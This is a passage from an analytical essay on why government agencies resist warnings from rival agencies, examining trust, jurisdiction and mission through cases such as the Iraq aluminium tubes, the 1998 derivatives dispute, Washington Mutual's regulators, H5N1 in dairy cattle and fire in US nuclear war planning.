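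In October 2002 the intelligence agencies' joint assessment sided with the CIA and treated the tubes as strong evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Energy Department disagreed about the tubes but agreed, based on other evidence, that Iraq was rebuilding the programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau rejected both claims. The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, and investigators later found that the tubes had been for rockets.

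In this case the CIA's warning was false, and its analysts discounted another agency's evidence that the danger was smaller than they thought. In the worked example, this mistake would lead B to spend 50 on a threat that did not justify it. Doubt about a rival can therefore lead an agency to raise a false alarm as easily as it can lead one to ignore a true warning.

The CIA's analysts had little reason to doubt the Energy Department's expertise or motives. The department's specialists knew more about centrifuges than the CIA's analysts did, and had nothing obvious to gain by playing down an Iraqi bomb. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's 2004 report on prewar intelligence about Iraq found that the information available at the time indicated the tubes were meant for rockets. When the CIA had contractors test the tubes, it left the Energy Department out, which suggests that the agency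 was not trying to find out whether it was wrong. A CIA analyst told the committee that the agency was paying for the tests and wanted to prove something with them.

But the experts disagreed about the tubes, so the analysts were not simply overruling them. The Silberman-Robb presidential commission reported in 2005 that the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's authority on foreign conventional weapons, had wrongly advised that the tubes were unlikely to be for rockets. The CIA also remembered that inspectors in 1991 had found Iraq much closer to a bomb than American intelligence had thought.

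Invented figures can illustrate how much difference the Army's mistake could have made. Suppose the analysts began with a 70% chance that the tubes were for centrifuges. If the Energy Department's specialists could tell centrifuge parts from rocket parts nine times in ten, their opinion should have cut the chance to about 21%. If the analysts then gave the Army's contrary opinion a third as much weight, multiplying the odds by three, the chance would have risen to about 44%. An analyst who trusted both groups of experts could reasonably have been undecided. The CIA's confidence needs further explanation, and attachment to its own theory is at least as plausible as dislike of the Energy Department.

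### What makes a warning persuasive

In *Warning about War*, Meyer, De Franco and Otto treat a warning as an attempt to persuade. Its success depends partly on the conflict and the political circumstances, but also on the relationship between the source and the recipient. The source can work on that relationship but can do little about a minister's political will.

Their subject is war, and many of their sources are diplomats, journalists and charities rather than rival agencies. The point still applies to agencies, since a warning from one to another also has to persuade someone. McNamara's reasoning about emus was good, but a sample of the virus persuaded the CDC sooner. Even a distrusted sender can use evidence that the recipient can examine, because the recipient doesn't have to take the sender's word for it. If the recipient can't examine the evidence, as with an informant's report,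 a third agency that both sides trust might do so. In a few fields, such as AI model testing, the recipient may be able to rerun the whole test.

If A's officials report a danger that embarrasses their own agency or will cost it money, B's officials have less reason to suspect them of exaggerating. A warning that ends with a request for a larger budget is harder to believe, even if the request is sensible, so A's officials could send the warning first and make the request separately.

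A good record helps less than one might expect. Even when A is honest and its alarm works as described, nine of every ten alarms are false. B's officials will remember those nine, and if they revise reputations as unevenly as the people in Yaniv and Kleinberger's studies, they may come to distrust an agency that is performing as promised. If A states the chance as "10%" rather than "serious", B's officials at least know in advance how many false alarms to expect.

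A's officials could also tell B about the threats they examined and dismissed. An honest A issues a warning in only about one case in ten, while an A that warns regardless of what it finds never dismisses a threat. B's officials normally hear only the warnings, so they cannot tell which kind of agency A is. A single dismissed threat would show them that A does not always warn, though they might still suspect that it does whenever its budget is at stake.

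## Jurisdiction: when accepting a warning concedes authority

Officials may trust a rival's evidence and still resist its warning, because agreeing could help the rival take over part of their work. The argument that jurisdiction stops warnings in this way has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A warning is a claim that a problem exists, and it often implies who should handle it.
2. An agency that agrees with a warning strengthens the sender's claim to authority over the problem.
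3. Agencies value authority.
4. Agencies therefore resist some warnings that they would otherwise believe.

Accepting a warning concedes authority only in some cases. If a river authority's divers report that a bridge may collapse, and the roads department is clearly responsible for bracing it, the department's engineers give up no authority by agreeing. They would give some up if the divers also proposed that the river authority inspect every bridge from now on, and the engineers accepted. Accepting a warning therefore concedes authority mainly when the sender wants a continuing role, or when nobody has settled which agency is responsible for the problem.

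Premise 2 can also fail, because officials who accept a warning and deal with the danger themselves may strengthen their own claim to the problem. Agreeing with a warning concedes authority most clearly when a rule links the two, as in two American disputes over financial regulation.

The conclusion also needs authority to matter more to officials than the harm they could prevent.

### What authority is worth

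In the worked example, B can spend 50 to prevent an expected loss of 100. Suppose that acting on A's warning would also reduce B's authority, perhaps by giving A a permanent say in how B runs its programme, and that B's officials value the lost authority at 60. Acting would then mean giving up 50 + 60 = 110 to prevent an expected loss of 100, so they refuse. They may fully accept A's 10% estimate, in which case they have ignored the warning without discounting it, and further evidence for the estimate would not change their decision.

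When B counts the 60 units it would lose by giving up authority, it acts only if the chance of disaster is above 110 ÷ 1,000, or 11%, instead of 5%. The public has no reason to count the 60, because A gains whatever authority B gives up. The public loses the 50 units that prevention would have saved.

If B's officials could commission their own study for 20 units and cite that instead of A's warning, acting would cost only 70 and they would go ahead. Concern for jurisdiction may therefore delay action more often than it prevents it. The concern would also be hard to detect, because B's files would show officials acting on their own evidence.

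An agency can also lose authority by refusing to act on a warning. If B's officials expect legislators to take away 300 units of authority after a disaster B could have prevented, their expected loss from refusing is 100 + 0.10 × 300 = 130. That is more than the 110 they expect to lose by acting, so they act. Officials who expect to retire before such a disaster may not count the 300.

### Wilson and Downs on what agencies want

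The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that agencies want autonomy, meaning few rivals and few constraints from their superiors, more than growth. The policy consultant who writes as davekasten lists several of Wilson's examples in a review of the book. The armed services accepted smaller budgets in return for less oversight, and the Agriculture Department tried to give away the food stamp programme, which made up two-thirds of its budget. Sales's account of hoarding also treats autonomy as important.

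Wilson advised executives who want to protect their agency's autonomy to look for tasks that nobody else performs, fight organisations that try to perform their agency's tasks, avoid tasks far from its mission, and "be wary of joint or cooperative ventures". *Friend or Foe?* (Busuioc, 2015) quotes some of this advice. An executive who followed Wilson's advice might welcome a warning about a danger that no other agency handled, but would resist one that came with a proposal for joint inspections.

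In The Regulatory Review's *Bureaucratic Breakdown*, the political scientist Donald Kettl explains that James Q. Wilson thought executives guard an agency's turf while operators do its basic work. Front-line staff at two agencies might therefore exchange warnings freely until their superiors notice and intervene.

The economist Anthony Downs had described agencies as more expansionist in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967). He divided policy into zones by how much influence a bureau has. In its heartland the bureau decides alone, in no-man's-land several bureaus have influence but none dominates, and in alien territory the bureau has no influence. The boundaries are uncertain and shifting, so officials react strongly even to small intrusions. In a passage quoted in *Turf Wars*, Downs also argued that each bureau must keep proving its worth to somebody who controls resources.

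If a new danger arises in no-man's-land, Downs's account implies that every agency should want responsibility for it, so they would agree that the danger is real and argue about who should handle it. On Wilson's account, agencies would want the task only if it suited them and they could have it to themselves. Otherwise they might prefer that nobody raised the subject. Wilson's examples show that Downs's account is incomplete, but not which kind of agency is more common.

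### A model of turf wars

*Turf Wars*, by Helios Herrera, Ernesto Reuben and Michael Ting, models an agency that already has jurisdiction over an issue. This "originator" can keep the issue, refer it entirely to a partner, or share it. Each agency with jurisdiction then decides whether to work on the issue, at a cost *k*. If it does, its output equals its productivity, a number between 0 and 1. Otherwise it produces nothing.

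Each agency receives a benefit of *m* times the total output, whoever produces it. The agencies also compete for a prize, such as public recognition, worth β times the total. An originator that keeps the issue is certain to win the prize. If it shares the issue, its chance of winning is (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1) ÷ 2, where *x*₁ is its own output and *x*₂ is its partner's. Sharing therefore increases the value of the prize but makes the originator less likely to win it.

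In one version of the experiment, the partner's productivity is 0.95, working costs 220 points, *m* is 9.5 and β is 361.

| Originator's productivity | Its payoff if it keeps the issue | Its payoff if it shares | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0, because working alone would not pay | 18 | Share, and leave the work to the partner |
| 0.75 | 58 | 42 | Keep |
| 0.95 | 132 | 141 | Share, and both work |

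A weak originator shares the issue because it could achieve little alone. A strong one shares because doing so doubles the prize and still leaves it an even chance of winning. An originator of middling strength keeps the issue to itself, although the two agencies would earn a combined 206 points if it shared and only 65 if it did not. The researchers call this inefficient outcome a turf war.

Making the prize less important can end the turf war. If β falls to 304 and *m* rises to 38, the middling originator gets 51 from sharing and 36.5 from keeping, so it shares. But the prize also gives agencies a reason to work, so they may do nothing if it is too small.

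The researchers tested the model on 192 people at Columbia University, who played 60 rounds with changing partners. Raising the prize increased output at first. When they raised it further, originators of middling productivity kept more projects to themselves and joint output fell, as the model predicted. In an earlier version by Herrera and Ting, the prize was fixed and each agency's ability was private, so sharing could signal ability. The later paper treats a fixed prize as an extension and reports broadly similar results.

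The model covers who works on a problem and does not include warnings. It applies to warnings if accepting one means letting the sender work on the problem. In that case, it predicts that the agencies most likely to resist are fairly capable ones facing a strong rival, with a lot of credit at stake. It also assumes that no legislature can order the originator to share.

### The 1998 dispute over derivatives

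A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. In a common type called a swap, one company pays another a fixed interest rate and receives a variable one. People trade some derivatives on exchanges and negotiate others privately, or "over the counter". The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a small American agency, regulates futures, which are exchange-traded contracts to buy or sell something later. In 1993 it exempted many swaps from most of its rules.

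On 7 May 1998 the CFTC, chaired by Brooksley Born, asked for comments on whether those exemptions still made sense. Its paper, *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998), reported that the main types of private contract had a face value of $28.7 trillion, up 154% since the end of 1994, although their market value was about 3% of that. It also mentioned several large losses. The CFTC wrote that it had "no preconceived result in mind" and left the exemptions in force.

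The heads of three larger agencies objected the same day: Robert Rubin of the Treasury, Alan Greenspan of the Federal Reserve and Arthur Levitt of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Their joint statement, released by the Treasury's Office of Public Affairs (1998), expressed "grave concerns" and seriously questioned the scope of the CFTC's jurisdiction. In June they proposed a law that would temporarily stop the CFTC from making new rules on swaps while a working group of the four agencies' heads studied the market.

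In July, the Treasury's deputy secretary, Lawrence Summers, gave the legal reasons in *Treasury Deputy Secretary Lawrence H. Summers Testimony Before the Senate Committee*. Futures had to trade on an exchange unless the CFTC exempted them, and it could not legally exempt futures based on certain securities, including company shares. If swaps were futures, private swaps based on those securities might be illegal, and courts might not enforce them. The CFTC could consider regulating swaps only if it believed that many of them were futures. Summers argued that the CFTC had therefore cast doubt on existing contracts merely by asking its questions. The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC all held that swaps were not futures.

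Levitt (1998), in *Testimony of Arthur Levitt, Chairman, U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*, said that in 1992 Congress had given the CFTC the power to exempt swaps, not to regulate them. He thought the questions needed the attention of Congress and all the financial regulators, not the CFTC alone.

In *Testimony of Brooksley Born, Chairperson, Commodity Futures Trading Commission*, Born (1998) replied that the law covered futures and options wherever people traded them. The working group itself had told Congress in 1994 that the CFTC could reconsider its exemptions and add conditions. Born also said CFTC staff had seen no market disruption since May. Summers offered only anecdotes of disruption, such as a software company that had reportedly decided to do its derivatives business in Britain.

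The legal worry had some basis, since Born agreed that contracts outside the exemptions might be illegal. But that doubt existed before May 1998, and the CFTC had said that its paper changed nobody's legal position.

There is also evidence that the agencies were protecting or seeking authority. The Project On Government Oversight's *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives* describes handwritten notes of a working group meeting that April. According to the notes, Rubin said he did not disagree with the substance of the CFTC's actions, but threatened to announce that the CFTC had no jurisdiction if it asked for public comment. Nobody knows who took the notes or how exact they are. Born told the Senate that officials from the three agencies had testified in June that they wanted to divide the CFTC's authority over these derivatives among their agencies. Their proposed law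 would have restrained only the CFTC and left the SEC free to finish its own rules.

However, the same people had turned down a similar suggestion from GAO, which was not their rival. GAO had recommended a review of how dealers sold derivatives. In March 1998 Rubin replied for the working group that it would not carry one out, and that each agency would decide its own role. The group's November 1999 report recommended excluding many derivatives from the CFTC's oversight, and in 2000 Congress left the private market almost unregulated. If the agencies had wanted this territory for themselves, as Downs would expect, they would probably have asked to regulate more of it.

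Born later suggested that some of the officials were motivated by a belief in free markets and others by a wish to keep the big banks happy. Rubin's reported remark that the financial community was "petrified" fits the second motive. Jurisdiction was probably a secondary motive for the three agencies, but it was a convenient objection because disputing the CFTC's right to ask the question let them avoid saying much about whether the market was dangerous. Sarah Rosen, an economic adviser at the White House, complained at the time that Treasury's draft testimony made "only the most cursory nod" at concerns about the market.

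The CFTC's paper was barely a warning, because the agency did not say that any particular harm was likely. Born came closer when she testified that under the proposed law no regulator could respond to a crisis in parts of the market. That September a hedge fund with large derivatives positions, Long-Term Capital Management, nearly collapsed, and the Federal Reserve arranged a $3.6 billion private rescue. In 2008 the government bailed out the insurer AIG, which had $79 billion of exposure to derivatives tied to mortgage products. Stricter rules might have reduced that exposure, but the connection is easier to see now than it was in 1998.

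### Washington Mutual

Washington Mutual was a savings bank with more than $300 billion in assets. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), a bureau of the Treasury, examined the bank and could order it to change its practices. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insured the bank's deposits. If the bank failed, the FDIC's insurance fund might have to cover the losses, so the FDIC needed to know how risky the bank was.

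OTS rated banks from 1, the best, to 5. It gave Washington Mutual a 2, meaning fundamentally sound, every year from 2001 to 2007, even as the bank moved into riskier mortgages. FDIC analysts, using their own scale of A to E, rated the bank B at the start of 2004, C by mid-2007 and E by mid-2008.

The Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010) describes how OTS limited the FDIC's access. Under a 2002 agreement between the regulators, the FDIC could send in extra examiners only if it showed that a bank was in danger. A rating of 3 or worse was enough. Otherwise the FDIC had to show, to OTS's satisfaction, that the bank's condition was deteriorating. The inspectors general called this circular, because the FDIC had to prove a high risk to get access and needed access to measure the risk.

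OTS also set the bank's rating, and agreeing that the bank deserved a 3 would have given the FDIC grounds to examine it. Under this rule, OTS could not accept the FDIC's view of the danger without conceding some control over examinations.

The FDIC asked for access to the bank every year from 2005 to 2008. In 2005 OTS agreed but kept the FDIC away from an affiliate that lent to people with poor credit. In 2006 OTS refused at first, and let the FDIC's resident examiner work on site alongside its own team only after both headquarters became involved. In 2007 it would not let FDIC examiners see the home loan files, arguing that reading them was examination work, not insurance work. The FDIC wanted the files because it was worried about the bank's lending standards, which later contributed to the bank's failure.

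By May 2008 the FDIC disagreed with OTS's plan to rate the bank 3. It thought the bank needed another $5 billion in capital, and in August it argued in writing for a 4. On 8 September a senior FDIC official told OTS that the FDIC intended to use its own rating of 4. OTS's chief operating officer replied that regional staff should follow the proper protocol first. The agencies agreed on a 4 on 18 September, and the bank failed a week later.

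To take enforcement action itself, the FDIC would have had to make a formal recommendation to OTS, wait up to 60 days, and then ask its own board, which included OTS's director. Officials thought persuading OTS to change the rating would be quicker.

Jurisdiction does not explain why OTS was so lenient about problems its own examiners had found. The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011) that OTS examiners identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank and its affiliate between 2004 and 2008. OTS staff did not discuss enforcement action until 2008. By the same-evidence test, OTS would probably have done little about the FDIC's evidence even if its own staff had produced it.

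The subcommittee blamed OTS's culture of deference to the bank's managers and the failure of OTS superiors to support their examiners. The bank supplied 12–15% of OTS's fee income, and OTS's director, John Reich, called it "my largest constituent". An agency that wants to please a bank has a reason to keep a stricter examiner away, regardless of any concern for its own authority.

Still, some of OTS's behaviour looks territorial. In its 2006 letter, OTS said it did not want FDIC staff to "actively participate" in its examinations, and the inspectors general found that it saw the FDIC's requests as an affront to its examiners' abilities. Relations had been good before 2005. The FDIC was then the main regulator of a smaller bank with the same parent company, and OTS routinely used FDIC examiners. That arrangement ended in 2005, when the smaller bank merged into Washington Mutual. But Washington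 Mutual also chose its riskier strategy that year, so the merger may not be what changed the relationship.

The resistance probably did less damage than it seems. The FDIC accepted the rating of 2 until 2008 because borrowers were still repaying their loans, and its visits did not lead it to object sooner. For most of the period it had concerns but did not clearly warn OTS. Reich blamed the failure on a $16.4 billion run on deposits after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WaMu failed because of run on bank, former regulatory chief says*. In the same hearing, Senator Carl Levin accused OTS of a petty turf war. Both men could be right, since a run can destroy a bank that regulators should have dealt with earlier.

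The FDIC sold Washington Mutual to JPMorgan Chase without any loss to the insurance fund. This was fortunate, because IndyMac, which had about a tenth of Washington Mutual's assets, had used up 24% of the fund when it failed in July 2008.

OTS lost control over its examinations after Congress voted in 2010 to abolish it and divide its work among other agencies, including the FDIC.

### When agencies cooperate anyway

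Busuioc's study helps explain why agencies guard some kinds of authority more than others. It compares two European Union agencies that depend on national authorities. Europol helps police forces fight cross-border crime, and Frontex coordinates control of the EU's external borders. Both deal with matters that governments consider central to their sovereignty, and in many countries one authority handles both policing and borders. Yet Busuioc found that national police were reluctant to cooperate with Europol in many of its main activities, while national border authorities supported Frontex.

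Busuioc argues that an agency depends on a reputation for doing something useful that nobody else does. If police forces give Europol their intelligence, they help build a body that could claim part of that role. Border authorities, by contrast, get help with a job that is still clearly theirs. If this is right, agencies will cooperate when it helps them do their main work without making them seem replaceable.

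This comparison is more informative than a study of a single failure, because the two agencies are alike in many ways. But it covers only two cases, and secrecy may explain part of the difference. Police intelligence often comes from informants, and a detective might refuse to share an informant's name with Europol even if Europol could never become a rival.

Cooperation can also increase an agency's freedom. Zhong's *A principal agent analysis of inter agency cooperation in EU border management* found that EU agencies working together on borders gained more discretion than legislators had originally given them. Wilson's warning against joint ventures may therefore be poor advice for an agency that has more to fear from its political superiors than from its partner.

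Guarding jurisdiction can also be good for the public. When one agency is clearly responsible for a bank, the bank's managers know whose orders to follow, and Congress knows whom to blame if the bank fails. The 2002 agreement had the reasonable aim of sparing banks duplicate examinations. In the worked example, if A and B both claimed the problem and each spent 50 on the same remedy, together they would spend the full 100 that prevention was worth. If each left the problem to the other, as agencies did before the attack on the Capitol, neither would prevent it.

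A sender can sometimes separate its warning from the question of authority. If A promises in writing that B will stay in charge, and B's officials believe it, the 60-unit loss disappears and B again loses only 50 by acting. The promise also gives them less reason to suspect A's motives. But A may believe that B is running the programme badly, as the FDIC had reason to believe of OTS. A would then have to choose between getting B to act on this danger and gaining the authority to prevent the next one.

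## Mission: warnings about things an agency does not think it is for

Agencies also neglect problems that already belong to them and that no rival is trying to take. Morton Halperin, who had worked on policy planning at the Defense Department and the National Security Council, explained this with the idea of organizational essence, which is the dominant group's view of what an agency's missions and capabilities should be. He introduced the idea in the 1974 first edition of *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy*, a book now credited to Halperin, Clapp and Kanter.

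Halperin's main examples were the American armed services. The pilots who ran the Air Force thought it existed to fly combat aircraft, above all to bomb the Soviet Union. They cared less about transporting the Army's soldiers or supporting them in battle. Naval officers agreed that the Navy's job was to control the seas, but disagreed about whether carriers, submarines or surface ships mattered most. The CIA was similarly divided between officials who analysed intelligence, those who recruited spies and those who ran covert operations to influence events abroad.

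People who hold these views rarely see them as self-interested. Ahne and McBrien (2012) stress in *Henry Kissinger, Bureaucratic Politics, and the 1973 War* that officials competing in this way believe they are pursuing the national interest.

In *Bureaucracy*, James Q. Wilson defines an agency's culture as its lasting way of thinking about its central tasks. An agency has a sense of mission, he says, when its staff and managers widely share and approve of that culture. davekasten recounts Wilson's example of the Social Security Administration, whose staff were so devoted to getting pensions to old people on time that they cheered when the agency extended their hours to nights and weekends. But when the agency also had to decide who was disabled enough to receive benefits, morale collapsed and it missed deadlines.

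Halperin's theory emphasises the interests of a dominant group, so an agency's essence should change when another group takes over, as when fighter pilots replaced bomber pilots at the top of the Air Force. Wilson's theory emphasises the staff's daily work, so a new leader might change little. The theories also differ about a warning that would bring an agency more money and influence but require unfamiliar work. The dominant group in Halperin's theory might welcome such a warning if the money helped its favoured programmes, while Wilson would expect the staff to resist. The Social Security example supports Wilson, because disability benefits made the agency larger but its staff still hated the work.

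### How a mission filters a warning

Training affects what staff notice. In Wilson's account, inspectors at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which enforces American workplace rules, concentrated on minor safety violations that were easy to write up. They paid less attention to health hazards, which were more serious but harder to measure. If a health agency warned such an office about a chemical that causes illness years later, the warning might reach an inspector who did not know what to look for, and the office would then ignore it without anyone deciding to.

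Promotion prospects affect which warnings staff follow up. Critics within the US Air Force have complained that the right career field matters more than ability for promotion. If that is true, an ambitious officer has little reason to spend a year on a warning about transport aircraft, and the officers who specialise in transport may lack the rank to get anything done about it.

Officials may also understand a warning but not count the harm as their agency's concern. In the worked example, suppose only 30% of the 1,000-unit loss falls within what B's officials see as their mission. They accept A's estimate of a 10% chance of disaster, but the expected loss they count is 0.10 × 300 = 30, which is less than the cost of acting, 50, so they do nothing. They would act only if the chance of disaster were above 50 ÷ 300, or about 17%.

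A can sometimes change this without new evidence that the disaster is likely. If A's officials show that another 250 units of the loss would fall on people B tries to protect, B's officials count an expected loss of 55 and spend the 50. A health agency might therefore do better to warn a farming ministry about lost milk than about hospital beds.

A third agency could also help. If agency C regards the other 700 units as its mission, it counts an expected loss of 70 and would pay the full 50 to prevent it. If only B has the power to act, C could offer to pay 30 of the cost. B would then pay 20 to prevent a loss it values at 30, and both agencies would be better off. But no agency will make this offer if none counts the other 700.

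A narrow mission helps staff get good at their work and care about it, and an agency that took every harm equally seriously would soon run out of money. Specialisation works well as long as each harm is the responsibility of an agency with the power to prevent it. For new threats that fit no existing agency's mission, davekasten suggests creating agencies that want the job, like the Office of Strategic Services (OSS) in the Second World War. However, the OSS had trouble getting other departments to listen to its intelligence, so a new agency may notice more warnings but still struggle to get others to act on them.

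### Neglecting a problem while guarding it

A narrow mission makes an agency neglect responsibilities it has but does not value, whereas concern for jurisdiction makes it defend the ones it wants. It may be happy to give away those it does not value, as the Agriculture Department tried to do with food stamps.

Some agencies both neglect a problem and refuse to let another agency take it on, and the US Navy's treatment of sea mines has elements of both. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon's Constant War--for Turf* reports the testimony of Thor Hansen, a retired admiral who had worked on a plan that might have let Air Force bombers lay mines in sea lanes. The Navy made clear that it did not like him helping the Air Force take some of its work. The Navy was also responsible for clearing mines, a different job from laying them, yet the United States entered the 1991 Gulf War short of minesweepers,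 a shortage that *Models of Crisis Decision Making* links to the services' cultures. Iraqi mines damaged two American warships that February.

In the worked example, B's officials will not spend 50 to prevent an expected loss that they value at 30. If C offers to do the whole job for nothing, they should accept. But if they think they would lose 60 units of authority by letting C in, accepting would leave them 30 worse off, so they refuse and nobody prevents the disaster.

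Rivalry can also push an agency to take up a task it has neglected. During the Vietnam War, the Army complained that the Air Force gave soldiers too little close air support (attacks on enemy forces near friendly troops) and started developing its own attack helicopter, the Cheyenne. The Air Force meanwhile began work on the AX, a specialised aircraft that became the A-10. It seems likely that the Air Force did this partly to keep the job from the Army, in which case concern for jurisdiction made it take seriously a task that its culture undervalued. The effect may not have lasted. *Models of Crisis Decision Making* notes that Air Force officers played down close air support again in 1991, and that the United States has failed to develop a dedicated replacement for the A-10.

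### Bird flu in dairy cattle

H5N1 is a type of bird flu that occasionally infects people. The current outbreak reached the United States in early 2022, and on 25 March 2024 the authorities confirmed the virus in dairy cows for the first time. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) is responsible for diseases of livestock, and the CDC for diseases of people. Most infected cows recover, so the worst harm would come if the virus adapted to people and caused a pandemic, which would mainly affect people outside farming. USDA's animal health service has long described its job as protecting the health and value of American agriculture, so its position resembles B's in the example.

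The first delay in detecting H5N1 in US dairy cows probably had little to do with mission or rivalry. Farmers saw symptoms in February, but nobody thought of cows as typical hosts for the virus, as PoultryMed's *Widespread H5N1 in US Dairy* (2026) explains. Even vets who cared only about human health would have had little reason to test for it.

Once they knew, officials still relied mainly on farmers to report sick animals. By 12 April they had counted 29 infected herds. Researchers tested milk from shops in 13 states between 13 April and 3 May and found genetic material from influenza A viruses in 36% of the samples. eFeedLink's *Significant presence of H5N1 viral RNA in US retail milk* (2026) reports that the positive samples included milk from five states with no reported outbreaks. Milk can travel a long way before anyone buys it, so the samples do not show exactly where the infected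 cows were. But 29 herds could not account for so many positives.

From 29 April, USDA required a negative test before cattle could move between states. By then, according to Think Global Health's *Course Correcting the U.S. Response to Bird Flu*, farmers had probably been moving infected cows for at least a month. USDA did not begin national testing of raw milk until December. The Congressional Research Service's *Avian Influenza (Bird Flu) in the United States* reports more than 1,074 infected herds in 17 states by 21 May 2025.

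USDA was also slow to share what it had. Virologists compare the genes of virus samples to work out how an outbreak is spreading and whether the virus is adapting to mammals. To do this, they need to know when and where each sample was taken. The Genetic Literacy Project reports that USDA's submissions to an international database were often late and lacked critical details. *USDA questioned about H5N1 information sharing* (Clayton, 2024) cites researchers who told CNN that some of the data "isn't very useful and is anything but transparent".

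USDA's mission could explain why it left out the details, because its own vets already knew which farms the samples came from and could trace infected herds without publishing anything. The details mattered more to scientists worried about the risk to people. But officials may also have been protecting farmers' privacy or checking the data before releasing them.

CDC staff wanted to test farmworkers but generally could not enter a farm unless its owner or the state let them in, so they depended on agriculture officials and vets, who had to keep farmers' trust. The head of the American Association of Bovine Practitioners, which represents cattle vets, acknowledged that some vets had to choose between their professional ethics and what their clients wanted. Farmers had reason to refuse testing because a positive result could stop them from selling cattle across state lines. Even a USDA official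 who cared deeply about human health would have met the same resistance.

USDA replies that it did act, and for people as well as cows. It says the April order helped limit the spread to new states, and it lists helping to protect farmworkers among the aims of its milk testing. In May 2024 it also offered money to affected farms that gave workers protective equipment or helped them join studies run with the CDC. The retail milk study partly supports this defence, because PoultryMed reports that the later federal measures significantly improved detection.

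Politics and staff losses may explain some of the later problems. In February 2025, Food Safety News' *Lawmakers ask President Trump to restore interagency communications* (2025) reported a letter from members of Congress complaining that the president had restricted communication between the CDC and USDA. An agency cannot pass on a warning if its superiors forbid it, whatever its mission. *USDA Lost 18 Percent of Workforce in First Six Months* (Henderson, 2026) reports that USDA's inspector general found that the department had lost about 18% of its workforce in the first half of 2025. Both developments came too late to explain what happened in the spring of 2024.

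GAO's *Experts Identified Actions to Improve Surveillance for Emerging Disease Threats* (2026) looks at disease surveillance more generally. It covers the health department's work and does not judge how USDA handled the dairy outbreak. The experts GAO consulted suggested, among other things, a leadership group drawn from several sectors and disciplines. Such a group might help if its members could commit money, as C does in the example, but less if they could only exchange views.

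USDA treats infected poultry much more strictly than infected dairy cows. It has whole flocks killed and pays the owners. This fits a mission of protecting agriculture, because the virus kills most infected chickens and threatens exports. But killing every infected dairy herd would cost a lot and destroy animals that mostly recover, so an official who gave equal weight to every kind of harm might also have treated cows differently. The slow start to wider milk testing is better evidence of a narrow mission, since testing costs little compared with a pandemic, though the delay may also reflect USDA's need for cooperation from states and farmers.

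Most human infections had been mild by early 2025, but that does not show that USDA was right to move slowly.

### Fire in American nuclear war plans

The United States drew up nuclear war plans for more than half a century without predicting the damage fire would cause. Lynn Eden, a researcher at Stanford University, asked why in *Whole World on Fire* (2004).

A nuclear explosion destroys buildings with a blast wave, but its intense heat also starts fires over a wide area. If the fires merge, the rising hot air draws in strong winds that feed them. CISAC's *Whole World on Fire*, a summary from Eden's research centre, points out that American bombs had caused massive fires in Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945. Yet planners left fire out when they calculated how much blast would wreck a particular target and how close a bomb of a given size had to explode.

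Eden traces this to what airmen wanted to do before the atomic bomb existed. American planners in the 1930s hoped to win wars by precision bombing, which meant hitting selected buildings with high explosives, and Atomic Archive's *Whole World on Fire* describes how their successors kept focusing on blast. After the war, the military recruited blast experts, paid for blast research, and turned the results into standard methods. Fire remained hard to predict partly because few people studied it, and planners could then cite the uncertainty as a reason to leave it out. Experts outside the military reinforced this neglect of fire.

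Eden calls a shared approach like this an organizational frame. It determines which problems people in an organisation try to solve and what counts as a solution. Eden (2006), in *Response to My Critics*, gives the example of a military briefing on the nuclear war plan. Officers reported what percentage of each type of target the weapons would destroy. When someone asked how many people the weapons would kill, the briefer replied, "What we're talking about here is counter-military operations," and carried on.

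The physicist Harold Brode and his colleagues treated the burning area as a single large system and argued that planners could predict fire damage. Another group of researchers modelled how fire spreads from place to place and concluded that nobody could predict it reliably. The military nearly included fire in its plans in the early 1990s but decided against it in 1992.

Rivalry does not seem necessary to explain any of this. Brode's group was not a competing agency trying to take over the planners' work. The planners also left out the best early evidence, which came from the military's own bombing. American aircraft burned down much of Tokyo with incendiary bombs in March 1945, so everyone in the Air Force must have known what fire did to cities. By the same-evidence test, the boundary between organisations made little difference.

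Eden's account, which is closer to Wilson's, covers both the late 1940s and the decades when the arsenal was large. A simpler explanation, which suits Halperin's emphasis on interests, is that planners wanted more weapons. If each bomb destroys more than the plans assume, the country needs fewer of them. This might help to account for the decades when the arsenal was large, but it fits the late 1940s poorly. In 1947 the United States had only about a dozen atomic bombs, so its planners had good reason to count all the damage each could do.

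Other scholars suggested different explanations. The historian Thomas Hughes thought planners might have found mass fire too horrible to contemplate, or feared that the public would find it repugnant, but Eden found no sign of either. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson wanted more attention paid to presidents and their policies. Eden replied that presidential orders left the military much autonomy over such calculations, and that she had seen no evidence that the Bush administration played a role in the 1992 decision. She acknowledged that research on more senior officers might reveal moral concerns she had missed.

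Eden's case depends partly on physics that remains in dispute. She believed that, for larger weapons exploding in or near cities, fire would usually destroy a wider area than blast, and that planners could predict fire damage about as well as blast damage. But she conceded that she might turn out to be wrong about the physics. The physicist Peter Zimmerman, reviewing *Whole World on Fire* in Physics Today, accuses Eden and Theodore Postol, a physicist who worked with her on part of the book, of relying on a conspiracy to explain the omission. That seems unfair, because an organizational frame doesn't require anyone to conceal anything. Zimmerman's doubts about the physics are a more serious objection, because if fire is unpredictable, planners had a good reason to leave it out of some calculations.

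Uncertainty about fire damage was not a good reason to leave it out of every estimate. Suppose a bomb's blast will certainly destroy 100 buildings, and there is an even chance that fire will destroy another 100. A planner who has to guarantee the destruction of a target can sensibly count only the first 100. But that count would badly mislead a president deciding whether to use the bomb, who should expect it to destroy 150 buildings on average and kill the people in them.

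Eden had little evidence about how British or Soviet planners treated fire. If planners without the American history of precision bombing also left fire out, the difficulty of the physics would explain the omission better than the frame does.

### Is the explanation circular?

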